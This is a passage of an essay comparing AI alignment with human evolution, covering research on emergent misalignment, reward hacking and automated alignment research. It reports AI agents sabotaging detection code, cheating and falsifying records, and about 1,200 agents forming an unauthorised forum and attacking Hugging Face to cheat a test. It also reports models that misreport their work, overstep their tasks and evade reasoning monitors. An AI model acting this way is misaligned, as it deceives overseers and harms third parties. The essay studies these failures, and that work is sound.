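The true heritability is hard to estimate. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, researchers neglected the question because they misread a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher to mean that it should be near zero. Twin and family studies put it at 25 to 50 per cent. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) calls the assumptions behind such studies problematic and instead looks for the influence of common genetic variants in the DNA of British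 and Dutch women. Estimates based on common variants are generally lower than those from twin studies. Birth rates also suggest a lower figure. Much of Europe has been below 2.1 children per woman for about two generations without the recovery that the twin studies would predict, although something else may have been pushing births down faster than selection pushed them up.

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) builds inherited fertility into population forecasts. The UN assumes that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term average. In Collins and Page's model it keeps rising, because people from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition*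 calls the idea highly plausible but cautions that the paper relies on strong assumptions. The model implies that the rise should already have begun, but fertility in rich countries has mostly fallen for half a century.

Selection is far too slow to offset the fall in fertility. World fertility has fallen by about 0.031 births per woman a year since 1990, according to UN figures, or 0.87 in a generation of 28 years. That is about nine times as fast as selection raises it in the first row of the table.

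### What selection now favours

Geneticists have also measured selection directly. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up small statistical associations between years of schooling and some 620,000 points in the genome. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children, about 3 per cent of the average, and men had 0.054 fewer. As a result, the average score has fallen by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade.

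The difference comes from very early births. Women with higher scores have fewer children in their twenties but make up for it after 30, so the link between score and number of children disappears if one leaves out children born to mothers of 21 or younger. Schooling explains only part of the link, because it was almost as strong among women who all left school after the compulsory ten years. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly measures a tendency to plan ahead and wait.

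Jonathan Beauchamp had found selection in the same direction among about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953 (discussed in Courtiol, Tropf and Mills, 2016, *When genes and environment disagree*). He estimated that selection alone would reduce schooling by about a month and a half per generation, at a time when actual schooling was rising much faster. Kong and colleagues also cite a rise in IQ scores of 3.0 points a decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times their highest estimate of the genetic effect and in the opposite direction.

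Polygenic scores are crude measures. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that the link between children's polygenic scores for education and their school results at 16 shrank by about a third after an adjustment for their parents' scores, so some of what looks genetic comes from the family or from who marries whom. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* points out that researchers also have little information about African and Asian populations. The direction of selection also depends on the society. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* finds that variants now linked with schooling became more common over the long term, the opposite of the recent Icelandic trend, although nobody knows what effects these variants had in people who had no schools.

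Selection therefore kept correcting humans throughout the break, but slowly, and only towards whatever raised births at the time. In twentieth-century Iceland, that included having children at a younger age. Given enough centuries, selection might produce a population with large families again, but those people would still not want genetic fitness. They would have new proxy drives, which could stop promoting fitness the next time their surroundings changed.

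### Foragers and office workers as separate training runs

Pope regards foragers and modern people as products of different training runs. Each brain starts from much the same genetic plan but learns its values from the life around it, and nobody in a modern city first learned to live as a forager and then moved there. The usual worry about AI, by contrast, concerns a single trained model that behaves well in training and badly in deployment. On Pope's reading, human history shows that one learning method produces different values from different experience, which would not surprise any AI developer, but it is not evidence that values already learned break down when the surroundings change.

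This weakens the analogy for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after its release. A closer human parallel would be the many adults whose surroundings changed after they had grown up. Their behaviour shows that the break happened within single lives as well as between generations. Iranian women who were having about two children each around 2000 had been children or teenagers when six per woman was normal. The Brazilian women who responded most to soap operas were aged 35 to 44.

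Pope could answer that these women were still learning, since he describes people as in training throughout their lives. He is right about that, but it makes the human case less reassuring, because a lifetime of feedback did not keep their behaviour close to fitness. A brain learns from pleasure, pain and other people's approval, and none of these changed in a way that protected fitness when sweeteners and long careers appeared. Someone who drinks a diet cola, for example, enjoys the sweetness and becomes more likely to buy another. People had plenty of feedback, but not feedback that was tied to fitness and arrived in time to change what they did.

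An AI system that kept learning while in use would resemble people more closely than a fixed chatbot does, but whether that made it safer would depend on what it learned from. An assistant that adjusted itself every day to its users' approval would get constant feedback but might learn to flatter them. Pope notes that evolution never intervenes when a person fails to learn behaviour that promotes fitness. Developers can intervene in an AI's learning, but they have to supply feedback that reflects what they want.

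Barnett and colleagues think developers can do this because their tools are much more precise than natural selection. Selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what the brain learns. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, so they compare it to a person's learning rather than to evolution. They argue that upbringing has predictable results. For example, someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This example works as long as the surroundings stay the same. Medieval Christians learned to condemn interest, but as trade grew, bankers found ways to hide it inside currency exchanges, and later generations gradually dropped the ban.

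### A designer who went away

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes accepts that evolution is a poor model for AI development and tries to rebuild the analogy without it. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to behave in ways that nearly maximise their genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, each for a sensible reason. She makes them dislike pain so that they avoid injury, and enjoy sweet food, especially when hungry, so that they eat it. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

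Much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of their tattoos. Others have altered the drives she gave them, taking Ozempic because they dislike their hunger and Adderall because they dislike their wandering attention. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore the land around them, but they also use it to explore video game landscapes without leaving the house. Byrnes thinks that most people don't chase pleasure directly, but that over long periods cultures seem to drift towards things that satisfy innate drives more strongly and directly than anything before.

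The story answers several objections to the evolutionary analogy. Ev can think ahead and run tests, and her humans learn continuously from the drives she chose. They still surprise her because she was away while they transformed their world. Her absence represents a period in which AI systems work things out and act without people understanding or approving the details. Byrnes thinks she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, so a single round of repairs would not have been enough.

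A commenter objected that Ev told her creations very little about what she wanted, giving them crude desires that matched fitness only roughly, whereas a language model learns from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of stories about how people felt. Another commenter argued more precisely that motives that depend on concepts should survive new inventions better than motives that depend on sensations. A detector on the tongue responds to sweetness wherever it occurs, including in sucralose, but somebody who cares about a concept such as nourishment can recognise that sucralose doesn't provide any.

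That seems to be an advantage for developers, provided that training attaches a model's motives to the intended concept. Byrnes replied to the first commenter that good behaviour in today's systems cannot settle the matter, because those systems have not yet gone through the kind of change that humans did, in which a system keeps inventing new options. He also doubts that tests before release could give much confidence, because he has spent his life among humans and can introspect on his own mind, yet has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He agrees that supervision while a system is working is "a bigger deal", since developers need not leave a system unsupervised for 100,000 years.

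### Is it easier to judge than to act?

Supervision would be easier if an AI's grasp of human wishes stayed ahead of its other abilities. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that it will, the reverse of Soares and Yudkowsky's claim. He had read a conjecture in a paper on training chatbots that a model that judges answers usually generalises better than the model that writes them. Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. People can have opinions about things that nobody can yet do, and an AI could learn those opinions before it learned the skills.

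Millidge's evidence from machine learning is the reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. It is often a small addition to a much larger network, and developers have never needed to put much effort into training it. Judging also allows for caution, because an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. Pessimism doesn't help an AI that is unsure how to build a bridge. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

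He sees the same thing in people. Small children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults find it far easier to criticise a government than to run one. He thinks most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to bring it about, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

These are good reasons to expect that capable AI systems will understand human values. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, because they expect a system to understand what people want without caring about it, and the human case supports them. Biologists can judge whether donating sperm would raise a man's fitness, and their judgement generalises to circumstances that no ancestor met, but they don't act on it. Developers do have an advantage, because a language model learns about human values before they train it to behave well. *Some reasons alignment doesn't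 generalise well* nevertheless argues that training will favour ability over alignment. Neural networks are biased towards simple solutions, and it argues that this bias helps a model that acts cleverly in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but gives much less help to one that acts in line with human values.

Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly on habit and partly by planning. He also accepts that a reward model which is reliable on ordinary answers may have weaknesses, and that a system trained to score highly could find them. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets the top score from the reward model. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. If it considers 1,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to find one. A more capable system searches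 harder, so it is more likely to find the reward model's mistakes even if the reward model is as accurate as before.

### Good behaviour with the wrong motive

Developers usually correct what a system does, but the same behaviour can come from different motives. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended principles they had been trained on beforehand. Approval of the behaviour alone could not have determined those values. Developers can also influence a model's values by explaining the intended principles, which evolution could not do with people.

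A sufficiently capable system might also behave well *because* it is in training. If it has a goal its developers would not like, and can predict that they will retrain it when they find out, it has a reason to hide the goal until they can no longer retrain it. Punishing bad behaviour could then make it more careful to hide the goal without changing the goal itself. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, since its developers trained it repeatedly until it made such claims.

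Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They are right that a motive isn't likely just because it's possible. But our reasons for trusting a colleague don't automatically carry over to an AI. We know a lot about other people, and nobody has rewarded the colleague thousands of times for looking generous.

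Human evolution offers no precedent for this kind of deception. Pretending would not have helped a forager, because natural selection depends on how many descendants people actually leave. A developer's feedback is much faster than natural selection, but in this one respect it is less reliable, because it depends on measures such as test results and human ratings, which a system can manipulate.

People can also check a smaller share of an AI system's decisions as it does more on its own. A reviewer who can check 200 decisions a day sees everything if the AI makes 200. If it makes 200,000 and one in 100,000 is harmful, it makes two harmful decisions a day, and a reviewer who picks decisions at random will need about 500 days to find one. By then the AI will have made about 1,000 harmful decisions. Automated monitors could check every decision, and a good reviewer would concentrate on the riskiest,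 but both have to be able to recognise harm.

Byrnes expects pressure to accept less supervision because much of an AI's usefulness comes from its independence. An AI running a company would have to keep working out new things in new fields, and nobody could approve each one in advance. He thinks much of today's optimism comes from watching people use chatbots as tools, where a person supplies most of the judgement and sees each result. Some hope that a system would be inventive only in doing its assigned task, and not in finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this might be achievable but won't happen by default.

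Supervisors can be mistaken too. Byrnes thinks some research on dangerous viruses risks a catastrophic leak for benefits far too small to justify it, and governments often pay for this research. An AI that followed its supervisors' wishes perfectly would help with the experiments. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need a source of good judgement other than their preferences, so their approval could no longer be the standard for correcting it.

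### How good the correction would have to be

An ongoing signal would break the analogy with evolution if it came faster than the system's situation changed, covered the situations in which the system acted, reached its motives as well as its behaviour, and led the developers to stop when something was wrong. A toy calculation shows how some of these conditions fit together. Suppose that the gap between what a system does and what its makers intended widens by *g* each year, and that every *T* years a correction closes a fraction *k* of it. The gap just before each correction eventually settles at:

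gap = *g* × *T* / *k*

For human births, let *g* be 0.031 a year and *T* one generation of 28 years. In the earlier illustration, selection closed 0.09 of a gap of 0.5 in the first generation, so *k* is about 0.19. The gap would settle at about 4.6 births per woman. A society that began with six births per woman would end up with fewer than 1.5, so selection alone would have done little to prevent the decline. If someone had kept correcting the gap, closing half of it every month, it would have stayed below 0.01 births per woman, which would have prevented the break.

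If corrections never reach the motive causing the trouble, or never cover the situations where it shows, *k* is zero and the gap keeps widening, however frequent they are. Governments that wanted more births have been close to this position. They could count every baby and change the law within a year, far faster than selection could respond, yet neither Romania's abortion ban nor Singapore's spending on parenthood brought large families back. Ev might have done no better with an annual census unless she could also change what people wanted.

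The calculation also assumes that developers can always make another correction, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. They divide the future into the time before an AI can resist its developers and the time after. Barnett and colleagues quote them as writing that ideas "can only be tested before the gap". A developer might reduce a fault every month and still fail if the remaining fault was enough to turn the system against its developers once they could no longer stop it.

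Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. If people engineered their children to be slightly cleverer in every generation, their descendants might eventually be able to overpower everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice problems and change course. Barnett and colleagues add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found faults and fixed them. This is good evidence that developers can correct faults that users notice. It is weaker evidence that they can correct faults that stay hidden while a system is weak, which are the faults that mainly worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

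A long middle period helps only if developers use it to correct faults. A company that carries on despite a warning gives up its main advantage over natural selection. But the evidence of a fault will often be ambiguous, and withdrawing a system costs money and may let a competitor get ahead. Byrnes's "cynical expectation" is that people will squander whatever time the transition to much more independent AI gives them.

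## What AI systems have shown so far

Researchers can test parts of this argument directly by training a language model badly on purpose, checking its behaviour at each stage and then trying to undo the damage. AI companies have also had models go wrong unintentionally. In the human case, new abilities and surroundings exposed an old gap between people's drives and what spreads their genes. A few of the AI failures look like that, but most of those produced in the laboratory don't.

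### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, by training it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

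Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Because a reward is only a number and doesn't describe a villain, they suspected that the model already had some representation of one.

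To find it, they used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into about two million components called features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it learns to predict text, and that training on bad advice strengthens its imitation of villains, who are more likely to give such advice.

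Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the likely source and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

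This kind of failure differs from the human one because training changes the model's dispositions while its options and abilities stay much the same. When people took up sweeteners and contraception, their options changed but their drives didn't. The model in these experiments already had a villainous persona, which training brought out because a developer rewarded the wrong behaviour, not because the model became more capable.

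### How suddenly it happens

Edward Turner and colleagues built small models that show the effect clearly and called them "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. According to Wang and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying coherent 99 per cent of the time. In some of the models, Turner's team let training alter only one tiny part of the network, to follow the change closely. They reported that the direction of this change turned abruptly during training, and that misaligned behaviour began at about the same point.

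Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a similar pattern in GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each open model on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved copies along the way, and compared these with copies of the same model trained on secure code. The table covers every run in which misalignment appeared.

| Model and run | Last saved step without clear misalignment | Share of the coding task learned by then |
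|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, alignment barely changed until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply, although the model had already learned nearly all of the task by then. A developer who watched only the coding score would have seen nothing unusual. This is close to what the smooth version of the warning predicts, except that the model was getting better at something its trainers should not have been teaching it.

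The effect is also far from universal, as only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights. The dates in the table depend on a threshold too, because a copy counts as safe until its difference from the secure version is statistically significant. A slow rise in that difference would cross the threshold at a particular step, just as a slow fall in births crosses the 10 per cent mark in a particular year.

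Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a smoother pattern. They plotted misalignment against training loss, mostly in Qwen models. In most cases misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell, following a logarithmic curve. Both results could be right, because the loss can fall a long way in a few steps. A change that looks smooth when plotted against the loss may therefore look sudden against time.

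The two teams disagree more seriously about whether a model can learn the task without the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein say it usually can if the developer stops training early. In five of the seven runs, the last safe copy had at least 90 per cent of the skill. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for how fast a model learned and found no run that fitted the data as well but stayed meaningfully better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill, while Zhang and colleagues measured fit to the data, and a model can pass most tests of a skill while it is still learning other patterns from the examples. Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments also used risky financial advice, which is closer to bad character than buggy code is. Schreiber and Goldstein found the skill and the misalignment harder to separate when they trained models on medical material, where stopping early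 avoided the problem in 67 per cent of cases.

Changes inside a network may give warning of a sudden change in its behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The villain feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. Demographers had no comparable measure before 1800. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misbehaviour, and they might not detect an unfamiliar fault this way.

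### Models that learn to cheat

Developers don't train commercial models on thousands of deliberately bad answers, so in a study described in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined a more realistic route that starts with reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating.

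The model learned to cheat, and its scores for deception and other misbehaviour on unrelated tests rose sharply at about the time the cheating became frequent. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder effect. The models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored zero on the study's main test of misalignment. Even so, the villain feature was more active in one of these models.

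This partly resembles the human case. A set of programming tests never measures exactly what the programmer wants, but the difference does no harm while a model can pass only by writing good code. It starts to matter once the model can find another way to pass, much as the difference between sweetness and calories did when people learned to make sweeteners without sugar. The resemblance is imperfect, because Anthropic's researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat instead of waiting until it was capable enough to discover it. The spread from cheating to sabotage also has no obvious human parallel, since artificial sweeteners did not weaken unrelated motives such as people's love for their children.

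### Repairs, and faults that hide

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and removed almost all of the misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after 35 steps, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies only to this type of misalignment.

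Attempts to prevent the change have had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes penalising a model during training if features linked to misalignment become too active. This works for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returns if training continues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports better results from removing the relevant directions in the network outright. The misalignment then did not return on a second pass.

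More troublingly, a repair may teach the model to behave well only in some settings. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some other tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern in several simpler experiments. They diluted the bad examples with harmless ones, or added harmless training afterwards. They then tested each model twice, the second time with a cue from the bad examples, such as a fishing trip or a request to format the answer as computer code.

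| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The harmless training in the last row helped a lot. Even with the cue, only about one answer in 240 was misaligned. But such a low rate also makes the fault hard to find. A tester who knew the right cue and collected 100 answers would have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

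Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on models that had picked up Hitler's identity from 90 answers matching his biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the training format. When the training examples included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, most of the models almost never did so. But repeating that instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and some models called themselves Hitler even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

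Stopping training early may hide faults too. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with hostile prompts, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 performed about as well as a model trained only on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B performed about as badly as the fully trained one.

These hidden faults show that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, much as human behaviour can promote fitness in one environment but not in another. But the human case is almost the reverse, because people's behaviour departs from fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, while these models misbehave in surroundings that resemble the bad part of their training.

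### Handing the repairs to AI

Developers are also starting to automate correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and making up facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models with two to seven billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

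The researchers scored a method on several tests of the same failure. For each one, they worked out how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

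For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on another test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also helped models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the evolutionary warning fairly well, because a single measure of success allowed solutions that improved only that measure.

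Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience of safety research to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans had one attempt and never saw their results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

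Monitoring of 1,601 runs caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of them, or about 38. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, or concealed that a method used forbidden data. The researchers excluded these runs, but could not exclude any cheating that their monitors missed.

The experiment is good evidence that developers can correct faults quickly and cheaply once they have several sound ways to measure them. It provides much less evidence about faults that nobody has defined, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues are the greater danger. Much of alignment research involves vague problems where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no system was trying to deceive anyone, and a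 company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

### What agents learn from each other

So far, every change has come from training. Human behaviour also changed because people learned from one another. Groups of AI agents can learn from one another too, by exchanging written messages while their weights stay fixed.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this in 2024 with a game in which agents could give away resources and the recipient got twice the amount given. After each generation, the richest half stayed, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Over ten generations, groups of agents using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while groups using GPT-4o did not. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name. Whole groups settled on one name without a leader, and a committed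 minority could sometimes make the others switch.

These experiments show that agents can form norms, but the norms didn't give them any new abilities. The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' study came closer to cumulative culture. They posted their results and code to a shared forum, ranked every method by its score, and could extend each other's work. Scores kept rising although the variety of approaches stayed flat or declined slightly, which suggests that much of the progress came from refining what already worked. People had set up the forum and chosen what counted as success.

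### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents set up an unauthorised forum. OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks and had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test would be scored so that they could pass it by cheating.

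What the agents could do together changed during those days, even though their weights did not. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. At first they often asked questions and made requests, and later they mostly shared information and ideas. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. The agents adopted terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other, although they still sometimes came into conflict. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with far more time.

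Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Other agents recruited them and pressured them to volunteer. A norm that spreads even though it makes those who follow it less likely to succeed looks a little like the small-family norm. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, since they were near the end of their runs or expected to fail anyway.

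The group's culture also contained errors. The agents assumed that the scorer would inspect how they had reached their answers, and spent much of their effort trying to get around this. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such an inspection. The belief spread from agent to agent, and nothing in their shared notes corrected it.

This case resembles human history more closely than any other AI case. Individual ability stayed constant while shared knowledge raised what the group could do, and the new options made it possible to get a passing score without doing the assigned work. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

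It is less clear that their motives changed. Many agents were trying to cheat before they found the board, so it may have given them a better way to do what they were already trying to do. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. If training rewarded runs in which such boards helped, it could have taught agents to use them, and the July episode would be partly a failure of training instead of something the agents developed among themselves. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Its three investigators also had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records, and some agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsifications, mostly small tests of a technique that one group had developed and shared.

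The board went from its first message to a mass attack in less than three days, which made correction difficult even for a company that can retrain its models. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring meant to flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

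The model had improved in another way. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This could be a small example of rising ability exposing an old gap. A model that keeps trying will more often reach a point where it can finish only by overstepping its authority than one that gives up at the first obstacle. Alternatively, training for persistence may have changed the model's tendency to respect limits. The reported results don't separate these explanations, or show whether the decline was sudden.

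OpenAI then intervened in ways that evolution could not have. It kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. It had also paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, and resumed only after cutting off the systems' internet access. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

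The replacement was not clearly better aligned than the model already on sale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the replacement performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if models increasingly recognise tests, an unchanged score means that alignment is getting worse. That is not necessarily true, but an unchanged score does become harder to interpret. So developers stopped one release and produced a model they considered acceptable, while the methods they used to judge it became less reliable.

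OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI described combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The same report mentions an OpenAI study of models that reason a lot about how developers will evaluate them. These models heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so a model that recognises a test can look worse than it is, as well as better.
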